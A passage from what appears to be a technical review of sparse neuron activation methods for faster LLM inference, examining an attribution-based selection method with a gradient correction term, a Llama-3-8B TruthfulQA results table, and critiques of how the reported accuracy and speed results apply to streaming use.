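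Offline selection clearly helped on this model, raising the BLEU score from 5.0 with neurons chosen only from the prompt to 25.7 with the task list. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, the new system scored 24.3 on SQuADv2, compared with 32.6 for CoreInfer and 29.7 for CoreInfer with random loading. A person also has to specify the task in advance, so a stream that switches from translation to summarisation would use the wrong list until someone changes it.

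### Gradient scores without a backward pass

Can a system use gradient scores online without paying for a backward pass? Song, Yin and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, a paper for the MLSys 2026 conference, propose a way to do this. They switch off the neurons with the lowest attribution scores at each step of generating text. They start from activation times gradient, but argue that switching off neurons in one layer changes the scores in later ones, and so add a correction:

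$$s_i = x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \frac12\, |x_i| \sqrt{\sum_k \Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k}\Big)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $F$ is the model's output and the sum runs over the neurons of the layer.

The square root is the same for every neuron in the layer, so the correction is proportional to activation magnitude. In the toy layer, the correction is 1.12 times the activation, which gives the four neurons scores of 12.2, 0.7, 9.4 and 1.1. Neuron 1 ranks first because it is the most active, and neuron 2 ranks last, although it is as influential as neuron 3.

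The correction can also outweigh the gradient. If all 10,240 neurons in a layer of Phi-2, one of the tested models, had gradients of equal size, the correction would be about 50 times larger than the original score, and the method would rank neurons almost entirely by magnitude. The measured results differ clearly from a magnitude ranking, so a few neurons probably have much larger gradients than the rest.

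The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark that the researchers scored with BLEU. The last column is the time to load the model and run one forward pass on an H100, with the weights stored in a format that leaves out zeros.

| Neurons kept | Activation magnitude | Activation times gradient | With the correction | Load and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1.16 s |
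| 30% | 6.9 | 2.5 | 11.8 | 3.53 s |
| 40% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 21.7 | 4.30 s |
| 60% | 15.8 | 5.0 | 26.1 | 6.09 s |
| 80% | 17.0 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 8.29 s |
| All | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 6.22 s (ordinary format) |

With the correction, the model keeps most of its BLEU score with 40% of its neurons and almost all of it with 60%. Song and colleagues describe the loss at 40% as within 5%, but the score falls by 4.9 points out of 26.5, which is 18%. BLEU is also a crude measure of answer quality. In one of their examples, an accurate and fluent answer scored 1.7.

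Uncorrected activation times gradient did worse than plain magnitude at every level from 20% to 80%. Its scores keep their sign, so neurons that strongly lower the output, like neuron 2 in the toy layer, are among the first removed, even though removing them can change the output a lot. Taking absolute values raised the result at 40% from 3.6 to 6.9, still below the 12.0 for magnitude. Song and colleagues also found that a separate cut-off for each layer worked better than one for the whole model, which is another reason to doubt the single ranking that Eswar and colleagues used.

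A backward pass can't save work during use because it starts from the model's output, and producing that output already requires the computation that selecting neurons is meant to avoid. Song and colleagues therefore propose calculating the scores offline on a small representative dataset and recording which neurons each step would keep. They then train a small network to predict these choices from the model's current hidden state. During use, the system selects neurons using only this predictor, without computing gradients.

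The accuracy results don't seem to test this arrangement. Song and colleagues write that for generated text they recalculated the scores at each forward pass, and they don't report the predictor's accuracy separately. If the predictor makes mistakes, the accuracy figures in the table are higher than a deployed system would reach.

The speed results are also hard to apply to a stream. At 40%, the total time falls by 31%, but Song and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to loading fewer weights, and a streaming system would load the model once and keep it in memory. Loading fewer weights also requires choosing the neurons before the model starts, whereas the accuracy tests used a new selection at every step.

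Like the task lists, the predictor can reproduce only choices similar to those in its offline data, so someone has to repeat the selection when a new class appears. AdaDeepStream's labelled window could supply the data for this, although Chambers didn't try it. After the network has been retrained with an output for the new class, computing gradient scores for 100 labelled images would take about two seconds, at 10 milliseconds per pass.
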